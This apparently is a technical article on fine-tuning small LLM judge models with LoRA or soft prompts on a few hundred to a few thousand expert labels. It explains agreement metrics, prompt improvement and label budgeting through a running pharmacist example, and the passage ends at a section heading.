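# Fine-tuning small judge models with LoRA on a few hundred to a few thousand expert labels: gains in agreement and savings in inference

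## Judge models, LoRA adapters and agreement with human raters

A judge model is a language model that scores, classifies or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use one to grade free text that has no answer key, such as a summary, a reply to a customer or a step in an agent's plan. Human experts can grade such text, but this is slow and expensive, so experts often grade a sample and a judge model grades the rest. This works only to the extent that the judge's verdicts match those the experts would have given.

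The quickest way to make a judge is to write instructions for a large general model, and many teams do only that. The alternative is to train a small open model, of roughly 0.2 to 30 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), on judgments that experts have already made. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to do this training, and teams have used it with a few hundred to a few thousand labels. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much closer the judge comes to the experts' judgments and how much less it costs to run.

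### What a judge receives and returns

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate outputs and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking or a choice. Judging is pointwise with one candidate and pairwise with two.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist grades a chatbot's answers to patients' questions about medicines. Under the written criteria, or rubric, an answer passes if it gives a correct dose and warns of any dangerous combination with medicines the patient mentions. One patient mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot gives only the usual adult dose. The pharmacist marks the answer "fail" because it doesn't warn that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. That verdict, attached to the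 question and answer, is one expert label.

A pointwise judge receives the rubric, the query and the response, and returns "pass" or "fail", perhaps with a reason. The prompts in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) follow this format. The judge's role and the rubric stay fixed, the query and response change from item to item, and the judge returns a score of 0 or 1 with a reason. Some criteria need extra material, such as a reference answer or a retrieved document. The paper's pairwise prompt is the same except for an added slot for a second response to the same query.

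Pairwise and pointwise judgments provide different information. A pairwise judge can correctly rank one answer about ibuprofen above another without establishing whether either is fit to send to a patient. Correct pointwise verdicts show which answer is better when one passes and the other fails, but not when both pass.

Many pairwise judges return scores. The fine-tuned judge in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) takes a question and two answers and returns a score for each answer, followed by an explanation. The higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. Because the scores come first, a user can stop the output there and save the time needed to generate the explanation. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), an open framework for running judges, also uses two scores, from 0 to 10, and converts their difference into a probability that answer B is better: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3(s_B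 − s_A))). Scores of 5 for A and 8 for B give 71%. Swapping the order of the answers can change a pairwise judge's verdict. Li and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to run the judge in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. This requires a second call.

A judge model that has the rubric can still disagree with the pharmacist, mostly because rubrics leave room for interpretation. "Dangerous" is a matter of degree, and the pharmacist may pass an answer that only advises the patient to ask before combining the drugs, while a model that hasn't been fine-tuned fails it. Zangooei and colleagues describe this in terms of a decision boundary. An off-the-shelf model applies the boundary it acquired in its earlier training, which rarely matches the one the user wants enforced. Fine-tuning on expert labels is meant to move the model's boundary closer to the user's.

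### How a LoRA adapter changes a model

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, big tables of numbers that multiply the signals passing through each layer. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry, and it leaves the user with a second complete model to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a new task calls for has low rank, which means that a product of two thin matrices can express it. They therefore freeze the original matrix W and learn only the change:

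W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is a small rank that the user chooses before training. For an input x, the layer computes Wx and adds (α/r)BAx, where the constant α scales the adapter's effect. A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them to d. During supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the rubric, the ibuprofen question and the chatbot's answer, and training adjusts A and B, but not W, to make "fail" a more probable output.

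Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the judge initially behaves exactly like its base model, and any later difference comes from training on the labels. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. With A random, B can change at the first step, and changes to A have more effect as B grows. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the effective learning rate therefore rises during training.

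LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices A and B have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the full matrix. For a d × k matrix, the count at rank r is r(d + k), so doubling the rank doubles it.

Even a very small LoRA adapter has ample capacity for a few thousand expert labels. Thinking Machines count about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter that covers all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, while a thousand pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most a thousand bits of information. Consistent with this comparison, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets in the company's experiments. However, an adapter with this much spare capacity could memorise every label without learning the experts' standard. Agreement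 therefore has to be measured on a held-out set, meaning examples that were not used for training or for choosing settings.

After training, the user can merge the adapter into the base model by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result. The merged judge has the same shape and speed as the base model, and subtracting (α/r)BA restores the original weights. Alternatively, the user can keep A and B in a separate file and have the server add the extra term during inference. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at rank 4, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred tasks needed about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. One copy of a base model can thus support several judges. Zangooei and colleagues, for example, trained six adapters for Qwen3-8B, one for each criterion. If the adapters are merged, requests for different judges cannot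 easily share a batch.

LoRA lowers the cost of training and storage, but by itself it doesn't make a judgment cheaper than one from the same base model. Inference, or running the finished judge, becomes cheaper when the adapted small model replaces a large one, or when it needs a shorter prompt or output.

### Measuring agreement

Accuracy, which the literature also calls raw agreement, is the share of items on which the judge's verdict equals the expert's. Take 100 held-out answers that both the pharmacist and the judge have graded:

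| | Pharmacist: pass | Pharmacist: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Judge: fail | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 65 + 15 = 80 answers, so accuracy is 80%. That is only 5 percentage points better than the 75% a judge would score by passing every answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), gives the formula as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Here the judge and the pharmacist each pass 75% of answers, so by chance they would both pass 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% and both fail 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, which makes p_e 62.5%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, while the judge that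 passes everything gets a kappa of zero. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The judge and the pharmacist disagree on 20% of answers, compared with the 37.5% expected by chance, which is a reduction of slightly less than half.

Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which two raters each use the same label 95% of the time. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is worse than chance. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, a prompted GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority of an expert panel on 78.0% of 164 items, with a kappa of 0.540. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adapt to context, two model judges agreed on 90.8% of items, but their kappa was only 0.453. These figures imply chance agreement of about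 52% in *MA-Bench* and 83% in *ContextAdapt*. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found kappas between model judges and human experts from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78.

Kappa can mislead in the opposite direction when nearly every item has the same label. It may be low even though the raters almost always agree, or change sharply because of a few items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside the corrected measures. It also helps to calculate an F1 score for each verdict. This is the number of items that both raters gave that verdict, divided by the average number that each rater gave it. The score is 65/75, or 87%, for "pass" and 15/25, or 60%, for "fail". Macro-F1, which is often reported as the main result, is the plain average of the two, here 73%. The pharmacist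 should care most about the 60%, because the judge passed ten of the 25 answers that should have failed.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance: it is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike kappa, it calculates chance disagreement from the labels pooled across raters, with a small correction for sample size. In the pharmacist's table, alpha is 0.469 and kappa is 0.467. The gap grows when one rater is more lenient than the other. People choose alpha mainly because it works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and can count a near miss on a five-point scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Haldar and Hockenmaier set it to treat all disagreements alike for yes-or-no labels and to take the order of the scores into account for ratings from 1 to 5. An alpha for graded scores therefore means little unless the study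 reports which setting it used.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures whether two raters put items in the same order. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It is unaffected by a constant shift in scores, which is a serious limitation for any judge that has to apply a cut-off. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.67 between a judge and one human expert over 180 outputs, although the expert scored on average 0.79 points higher. The gap was 0.40 for outputs the judge rated 4 to 5 and 1.44 for those it rated 1 to 2. A pass mark applied to that judge's scores would fail many outputs that the expert would pass. The expert could also see the judge's scores while rating, which probably inflated the correlation. Ordinary linear correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift. Of 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025),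 36 cleared a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those reached the top tier on kappa.

Correlations also depend on what the study ranks. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with human preferences in two ways, by kappa on single comparisons and by Spearman correlation on the resulting ranking of 20 models. Qwen3.5-9B had a kappa of 0.12 and a Spearman of 0.75, while the much larger Qwen3.5-122B had 0.15 and 0.69. The confidence intervals on the Spearman figures were too wide (0.41 to 0.93 for the smaller model) for the reversal to be meaningful. The gap between the two measures is more important. Errors on single answers partly cancel when averaged over many, so a judge can rank whole systems tolerably well and still be of little use for deciding whether a particular answer should reach a patient.

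Agreement figures for a judge depend on whose labels it is compared with. Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM reaches over 90% agreement with GPT-4, the larger model whose judgments it was trained to reproduce. They compare this with 82% agreement between humans, but the 90% measures how well JudgeLM copies GPT-4. Human raters also disagree among themselves. Pairs of experts in *MA-Bench* reached a mean kappa of only 0.43, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when raters disagree, scoring against pooled labels can make a judge appear to equal or surpass humans. Any target for a judge therefore needs a ceiling based on how well humans agree with each other.

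### Gain over the base model and lead over a large judge

If the pharmacist's fine-tuned judge reaches a kappa of 0.65, that score can be compared with its base model's or with a large prompted judge's, and reports often switch between the two comparisons. Comparing it with the base model, given the same rubric and held-out answers, shows how much it gained from training on the labels. Comparing it with a large prompted judge shows whether it can replace the larger model. Zangooei and colleagues make both comparisons on the same test items. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for Qwen3-8B before and after plain LoRA training on 792 to 1,400 labelled examples per criterion, alongside the best score among three large prompted models (GPT 5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) on each criterion.

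| Criterion | Base model | After LoRA | Best large judge | Gain over base | Lead over large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as AI-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 53.9 | +7.0 | +17.1 |
| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 78.9 | +21.9 | +10.5 |
| Unsafe content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 84.0 | +12.2 | +4.6 |
| Hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 91.0 | +6.2 | +3.9 |
| Tool parameters | 71.6 | 88.8 | 92.0 | +17.2 | −3.2 |
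| Correctness | 78.5 | 94.5 | 90.6 | +16.0 | +3.9 |

The last two columns show that the gain from training and the lead over the large models are only loosely related, so the lead is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning helped. On tool parameters (whether an agent called a software tool with the right arguments), training added 17 points, but the small judge still trailed the large models. On spotting AI-written text, training added only 7 points, nearly the smallest gain, yet the small judge had its widest lead.

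GPT 5.6 scored 35.9 on that odd row, while a judge that gave every item the same verdict would score about 33 on a balanced set. The most likely explanation is that the prompt and the labels used different cutoffs between verdicts. The labels came from a majority vote of five large models, not from experts, and each large judge was run only once, with an untuned prompt. A lead over a large judge therefore depends partly on how much work went into the large judge's prompt.

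Many studies compare a fine-tuned judge with other models but not with its own base model. Zhu and colleagues compare JudgeLM with GPT-3.5 and with other trained judges, but their main results have a blank row for Vicuna-13B, which is from the family of base models they started with. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concludes that fine-tuned judges do very well on test data like their training data but cannot replace GPT-4 in general. That is compatible with a large gain over the base model on a single rubric. Lushtaku and colleagues find a kappa of 0.08 for Skywork-Critic-70B, a fine-tuned judge, and 0.17 for the smaller Gemma 4 31B with a tuned prompt. These figures are a good reason to prefer Gemma for general preferences, but they don't show whether training improved Skywork's own base model.

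The gain over the base model can also overstate how much the model learned from the labels. If the base model had a careless prompt, some of the gain only makes up for bad instructions, and a better prompt would have achieved that part without any training.

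## Testing the untrained judge and improving its prompt first

The untrained judge is worth testing on one or two hundred expert-graded examples before anyone pays for a large set of labels, to see how its grades differ from the experts'. A single kappa or accuracy figure doesn't help much, because different faults can produce the same number. Some faults need only a better prompt, some need labels, and one will remain after almost any amount of labelling.

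### Four causes of disagreement

The judge may produce output in a format that the receiving program can't use. It may invert the scale, shift it or use only a few of its scores. It may give some criteria more weight than the experts do. It may also lack access to the fact on which the verdict depends.

A confusion matrix, a table of counts like the one for the pharmacist's pass-or-fail verdicts, helps to tell these apart. With the expert's scores as rows and the judge's as columns, agreement lies on the diagonal. Suppose the pharmacist now scores each answer from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe and complete). Each cause would leave a different pattern in the matrix:

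| Cause | Pattern in the matrix | What a few hundred labels can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable format | Many items fall in an extra column for "no valid score" | Little; restricting the output to valid scores needs no labels |
| Inverted scale | Counts lie along the opposite diagonal | Expose the reversal, which a clearer rubric or a line of code can fix |
| Shifted scale | Counts form a band beside the diagonal | Estimate the correction |
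| Collapsed scale | One or two columns hold nearly everything | Help to choose a better prompt, or train the judge |
| Different priorities | Errors scatter, but lean one way once the items are split by type of fault | Teach the priorities, if each type of fault occurs often enough |
| Missing fact | Rows look alike although the expert's scores differ | Almost nothing; the judge needs the fact |

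Format faults are easy to miss. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, could not process up to 20% of the outputs from Qwen3.5-2B, a small judge, compared with under 3% for seven others. If a team drops such items before computing agreement, the result will not show the fault. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that a Google batch service ignored their required output structure in all 20 tests of one documented setting and followed it in all 20 tests of another. Requests for only a score had not exposed the problem. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed a criterion, then marked the criterion as met. The criterion was negative, requiring the response not to ask follow-up questions. In a confusion matrix this error looks like any other wrong verdict, so someone has to read the explanations to find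 it.

Even judges that rank answers sensibly often misuse the rating scale. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks by workers who reported experience in the relevant occupation. A score of 7 or more on the 1-to-9 scale counted as acceptable. Every configuration ranked answers better than chance, but they accepted between 3.0% and 97.9% of answers, while the workers accepted 61.1%. Fine-tuning does not always prevent this problem, as two fine-tuned judges in the comparison, which scored one answer at a time, accepted about 90%.

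A shifted scale is the easiest fault to correct with labels, because the judge doesn't have to change. Subasic and colleagues tested 17 ways of remapping a judge's scores and preferred quantile matching, which aligns the distribution of the judge's scores with that of the expert's. For example, if the judge gives 40% of answers a 2 or less, and the pharmacist gives 40% of answers a 3 or less, the judge's 2 becomes a 3. Across five datasets, this cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. With the streaming and batch methods, the typical error was about 9% above each run's best after 100 labels, and 5 to 6% above it after 200.

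Remapping did not make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones, as the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after. Quantile matching never reverses the order of scores, so it would not correct an inverted scale. Lyu and Thompson removed almost all of the average bias this way, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because each answer had only one rater.

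The best way to correct a judge's scores also depends on the number of labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that with fewer than about 40 labelled items, rescaling is unreliable and putting the same items in the prompt as examples works better. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple linear correction reproduced the distribution of human scores better with 100 labels, and a flexible one did better with 1,500. Remapping can also reduce agreement with humans. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a remap that turned many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s into 4s and lowered the judge's rank correlation with humans on one set of summaries from 0.62 to 0.54.

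Remapping scores cannot separate answers that all received a 2. The model may still have assigned different probabilities to the possible scores for each answer. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, use these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the possible scores. A different prompt may also spread the scores out again.

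Differences in priorities are harder to see. Huynh and colleagues used a dataset in which the same experts gave each response an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The rank correlation between the overall score and the share of "yes" answers was only about 0.54. One plausible reason is that the experts gave some questions more weight than others, while the share counts them all equally. In the pharmacist's case, a judge might penalize a missing greeting as heavily as a missing warning. Its errors would look random in the full matrix, but a separate matrix for answers that lack a warning would show that the judge consistently scores them too high. A few hundred labels can correct this, through training or weights on separate criteria, if enough of them involve these faults.

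Labels are close to useless when the judge's input lacks the relevant fact. If the prompt omits the message in which the patient mentions warfarin, it shows only a correct adult dose of ibuprofen. The pharmacist's "fail" is then attached to an input that looks just like others marked "pass", and training on it can teach the judge only to guess or to rely on a spurious cue. A length limit that cuts off part of a long conversation has the same effect. Sometimes the prompt includes the message, but the model hasn't learned that the two drugs interact. The matrix can't be used to reliably distinguish a missing fact from a difference in priorities. Adding the fact to the prompt for the disputed items and running them again tests this directly.

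### Soft prompts on FairBotBench

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how far a prompt, and then training, can improve a small judge. The study used the English part of FairBotBench, a set of conversations between customers and online-shop chatbots. Three annotators scored each chatbot reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for bias, toxicity and personalization. The English part has 9,615 training turns and 1,941 test turns, each made up of one customer message and the reply. The judges were Qwen 3.5 at 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 at 1 billion and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion.

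Each untrained model received either a short rubric with five score levels or the longer guideline written for the annotators. With the short rubric, agreement was often far below zero. Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −.539 on toxicity. Reversing its scores, so that 1 became 5 and 2 became 4, raised alpha to .391. If Llama had given every reply the same score, reversing the scores could not have raised alpha above about zero, so its scores did contain information about toxicity, but mostly in reverse order.

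The Qwen models had a different problem, which was that they gave mostly 1s and 2s on bias and toxicity, while the annotators' bias scores centred on 3 and their toxicity scores were mostly 4s and 5s. This gap lowers alpha sharply because alpha pools the two raters' labels. If a judge scored every reply 1 and the annotators scored every reply 5, alpha would be about −1, even though the judge hadn't ranked any replies in the wrong order.

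Replacing the short rubric with the guideline raised Qwen 3.5 9B from −.398 to .757 on toxicity, and Llama 3.1 8B from −.539 to .644, without training either model on any labels. On the short rubric's toxicity scale, 5 means "non-toxic", which is easy to misread. The guideline explicitly states that 1 is worst and 5 is best, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. The guideline helped all four models on toxicity, but its effects on bias and personalization were mixed.

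Janusko and colleagues then trained a soft prompt for each model and each of the three dimensions. A language model converts each piece of input text into a vector. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors (these had 32) placed before the text that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only these vectors to make the annotators' rounded average score a more probable output, while the model's weights stay frozen. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this comes to 131,072 trained numbers, the same as a rank-16 LoRA adapter on one 4096 × 4096 matrix.

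With the short rubric still in the prompt, training raised agreement in all 12 combinations of model and dimension. The smallest Qwen went from −.762 to .746 on bias and from −.754 to .735 on toxicity. The trained judges also beat the same models prompted with the guideline, though by much less. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B averaged .752 over three training runs, compared with .644 for the untrained model with the guideline. The experiments did not include training with the guideline in the prompt, so it is unclear how far the two improvements would add up.

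The trained Qwen 3.5 9B beat both hosted judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B clearly beat both on personalization, and its errors on bias and toxicity were about as large as GPT-5.6 Terra's. Llama 3.2 1B did worse than both. The hosted judges received only the short rubric, without the guideline that had raised toxicity scores for every small model. The guideline might have raised their scores too, so the lead over them is weaker evidence than the gain over the untrained models.

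Janusko and colleagues tested whether adding any vectors, even untrained ones, would stop a model from giving everything the same score. They placed 32 random vectors before the same rubric, using ten random seeds and two ways of setting the vectors' size. The random vectors sometimes improved the worst baselines. But the trained vectors did better in every case except Llama 3.2 1B on bias when its training had started from random values, so most of the gain came from the labels.

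They also removed the rubric from the two larger models, leaving only the trained vectors to indicate the task. Alpha rose by between .028 and .082 for Qwen 3.5 9B. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on every dimension, falling from .752 to .583 on toxicity. Qwen's small rise may come from a change in how the authors read the score. In this test they took the most probable of the five digits, which rules out an invalid output. Even so, the vectors had evidently encoded much of the task.

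The toxicity judges transferred to other text, but less well. ToxiGen is a dataset of isolated statements with human toxicity ratings, not conversations between a customer and a chatbot. On its 940 test items, three of the four untrained models had negative alphas. Training on FairBotBench raised alpha for all four. Qwen 3.5 9B scored highest at .619, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at .410.

For a team with about a thousand expert labels, these results are encouraging but indirect. Janusko and colleagues had nearly ten times as many labels, each averaged over three annotators. They did not report how the gain shrinks with fewer labels or compare soft prompts with LoRA. For the main comparisons, they used the test set to choose between two starting points for each soft prompt, which slightly inflates the trained judges' results. The large gains mostly reflect how badly the untrained models used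 the scale. Janusko and colleagues interpret soft prompts as largely a way of mapping what a model already represents onto the annotators' scale, though they could not rule out that training added new information.

### What better prompts and repeated calls achieve

The annotators in that study already had a guideline, but teams without one have to improve the rubric themselves. Huynh and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges of student essays. They added background and three scored examples, and used a separate call for each criterion. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters rose on every criterion. On word choice, for example, the rank correlation rose from 0.439 to 0.554. For Llama, the separate calls mattered more, and adding the examples and background sometimes lowered agreement. Separate calls helped most on the yes-or-no questions about whether a response had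 followed instructions. When GPT-4o answered all of these in one call, it heavily favored "yes" and the correlation was 0.167, compared with 0.464 when each question had its own call.

Having models rewrite a rubric without human labels can make judges agree more with each other but not with experts. Han and Kim had five judges apply a rubric, found the clauses on which they disagreed most, and had another model rewrite those clauses. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, this raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. Rank correlation with the experts did not improve, changing by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. When randomly chosen clauses were rewritten instead, agreement among the judges changed little, and agreement with the experts was, if anything, slightly higher than after the targeted rewrites (0.516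 against 0.494). On two other benchmarks, of medical conversations and open-ended chat, neither kind of agreement clearly changed.

A model rewriting the prompt might define a "dangerous combination" as any interaction listed in a drug database. Every judge could then apply the clause consistently and still fail answers that the pharmacist considers safe. Disagreement among judges is a good way to find an unclear clause, but the correct meaning can come only from the pharmacist or the pharmacist's labels.

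Prompt search uses labels to make such choices automatically. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) applied it to streams of 500 FairBotBench turns, with GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 26B as judges. At intervals, a program tested changes to the prompt on the turns labelled so far and kept those that reduced the error. Some methods used a larger model to propose new instructions based on the judge's mistakes, some rewrote only the rubric, and others searched for the best set of examples. After 163 labelled turns, one of the rubric-rewriting methods had cut GPT-5.4 nano's median error to 0.37 points, 58% lower than with the first prompt.

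Part of that gain depended on the mix of good and bad replies. When the researchers abruptly changed the mix, the rewritten rubric did 12% worse than the first prompt. In another set of streams, its error rose to more than twice the first prompt's and stayed there until a later round of revision. A combination of rewritten instructions and selected examples remained 14 to 26% ahead after the same changes. The first prompt was also a weak baseline. A model had generated it, and the version for bias included an instruction to score each reply "relative to the others", although the judge saw only one reply at a time.

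Improving the prompt may help less if the starting prompt is already reasonable. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings for pairwise judges of general preferences. The output format mattered almost as much as the choice of model, especially for small judges, and asking for one score per answer worked best. Examples in the prompt helped large models but worsened the performance of small ones. The best judge under 10 billion parameters agreed with people on 45% of comparisons that allowed ties, compared with 42% and 38% for two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judges. But Qwen2.5-7B also reached 45% with a default prompt, on a different sample of the same data. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking of formats may not hold for current models.

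Prompt gains measured on small tests are less certain than they look. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that adding labelled examples to a judge's prompt raised agreement from 0.80 to 0.86. The test had ten samples, so a few changed scores could account for the difference.

A team can also call the same judge several times and average the scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on RewardBench 2, where a judge must pick the one correct response from four. Averaging eight scores per response raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what to look for, such as factual accuracy, raised it by 3.0 points at almost no extra cost, and the two together reached 83.6%. Smaller models gained more from averaging,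 with GPT-5.4 nano rising from about 52% to 71.4%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three calls.

Fewer ties explain much of this improvement. Lail and Markham counted a tie for first place as an error, and averaging reduced ties from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%. A judge that returns only "pass" or "fail" may therefore gain less. Averaging also can't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, judges that combined several scores still typically rated answers 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than the workers did on the nine-point scale.

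### Measuring the gain against the best prompt

On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B's alpha was 1.29 higher with the trained soft prompt than with the short rubric, but 0.11 higher than with the guideline. Gains from training should be measured against the best prompt available. A team that already has the guideline should therefore expect a gain of about 0.11 and weigh that against the cost of collecting labels and training.

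Improving a small judge's prompt means including the experts' full instructions, making sure that every output contains a valid score, and checking that the judge has not inverted the scale. It is also worth trying a separate call for each criterion, and prompts with and without examples. If the judge returns graded scores, the untrained version's scores should be remapped with a small lookup table fitted to the same labels used to train the other version. Otherwise the measured gain from training will include a correction that the table could have made. Prompts should be chosen using development labels, with the held-out set kept for the final comparison. Any large judge in the comparison should also use the improved prompt.

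## Collecting and splitting the labels, and the smallest gain they can show

Expert labels are often the most expensive part of fine-tuning a small judge. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) priced a medical label at about $42, assuming five minutes of a specialist's time at $500 an hour. At that rate, 300 labels cost $12,500 and 2,000 cost about $83,000. The labeled examples have to be split into a training set, a development set for choosing prompts and settings, and a held-out set for measuring the result. Some items also need a label from a second expert to measure how well the experts agree.

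### Choosing which outputs to label

A random sample of the outputs that the judge will grade is the natural starting point, because accuracy on that sample estimates accuracy in use. Other schemes select the items expected to be most informative. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes labelling the texts on which a model's reported confidence is lowest, and training a second model to predict where the first will be wrong. But in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), none of four selection schemes consistently beat random sampling for training hate-speech classifiers, whether people or language models supplied the labels. That result may not fully apply here, because those classifiers were not generative judges.

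Unell and colleagues chose test items differently. They had several large models score every output and drew 20 random subsets. Humans then labelled the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models was closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. With budgets of 5 to 50 labels, this method reached the same error as random selection with about a third fewer labels on average. But it beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials, and its advantage shrank as the budget grew. On this evidence, a team with several hundred labels has little reason to give up random sampling.

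Random sampling works badly when failures are rare. If 5% of a chatbot's answers deserve a "fail", 300 random labels will include about 15 failures. If a judge catches about 80% of failures, estimating that rate to within 10 points takes about 60 failures, or some 1,200 random labels. Even a judge that caught all 60 could be missing up to 5% of failures in general.

The usual remedy is to label more of the outputs that look suspect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used scores from a first judge to balance a tuning sample of 540 items and a held-out sample of 108. The annotators didn't see those scores, which might have swayed their labels. For the same reason, experts should label held-out items from scratch, even though correcting a model's draft labels is faster.

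Oversampling changes the mix of items, so we have to reweight overall accuracy to match the real mix. Suppose the untrained judge flags 10% of all answers, and the pharmacist labels 150 flagged and 150 unflagged ones. If the fine-tuned judge is right on 70% of the flagged answers and 90% of the unflagged ones, its raw accuracy is 80%. On the real mix it is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 90 = 88%. The pharmacist has to label unflagged answers too, because they include any failures that the untrained judge missed.

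### One label or several per item

Even though experts make mistakes, buying one label each for more items is usually a better way to compare two judges than buying three labels per item and taking the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that one label per item is the best use of a fixed budget for finding the better of two binary classifiers with noisy labels.

Suppose each label is correct 90% of the time. When two judges give different verdicts, a wrong label counts in favor of the wrong judge, so a true lead of 5 points is measured as 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 points. A majority of three labels is correct 97.2% of the time, which raises the measured lead by 18%, to 4.7 points. But 300 labels then cover only 100 items, which makes the random error √3 times as large, an increase of 73%.

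*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, predicting how a panel of raters would vote. A second label on the same item helped, but spreading the budget over more items helped more in all 15 simulated settings.

The calculation changes when the disagreement between raters itself matters, for example when a judge should predict what share of people would find a reply toxic. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the cheapest reliable design for such evaluations almost always had more than ten raters per item. The total could still be 1,000 labels or fewer, but these would cover fewer than 100 items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for one toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis allowed for each rater's habits across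 items.

Whether to merge conflicting labels depends on the same distinction. If the experts are trying to apply one standard, a conflict is either a slip, which a majority vote can correct, or a sign that the rubric needs rewriting. If reasonable people can differ, a majority vote discards information about how the raters split. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates this with two items that get the same merged label although the raters split very differently. Keeping every label as a separate training example preserves the split. With two "fails" and one "pass", training pushes the judge's probability of "fail" towards two thirds instead of one. Teams should store the separate labels in either case, since they can merge them later.

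A second label on about 100 items is still worth getting, because without it nobody can tell how well the experts agree. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises having a second expert check a small subset early and revising the rubric if kappa is below 0.61. If there is only one expert, they can relabel a random 10% a week later without seeing their earlier verdicts. This can expose an unstable rubric, but it won't reveal an opinion that the expert holds consistently and other experts would reject.

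### The human ceiling

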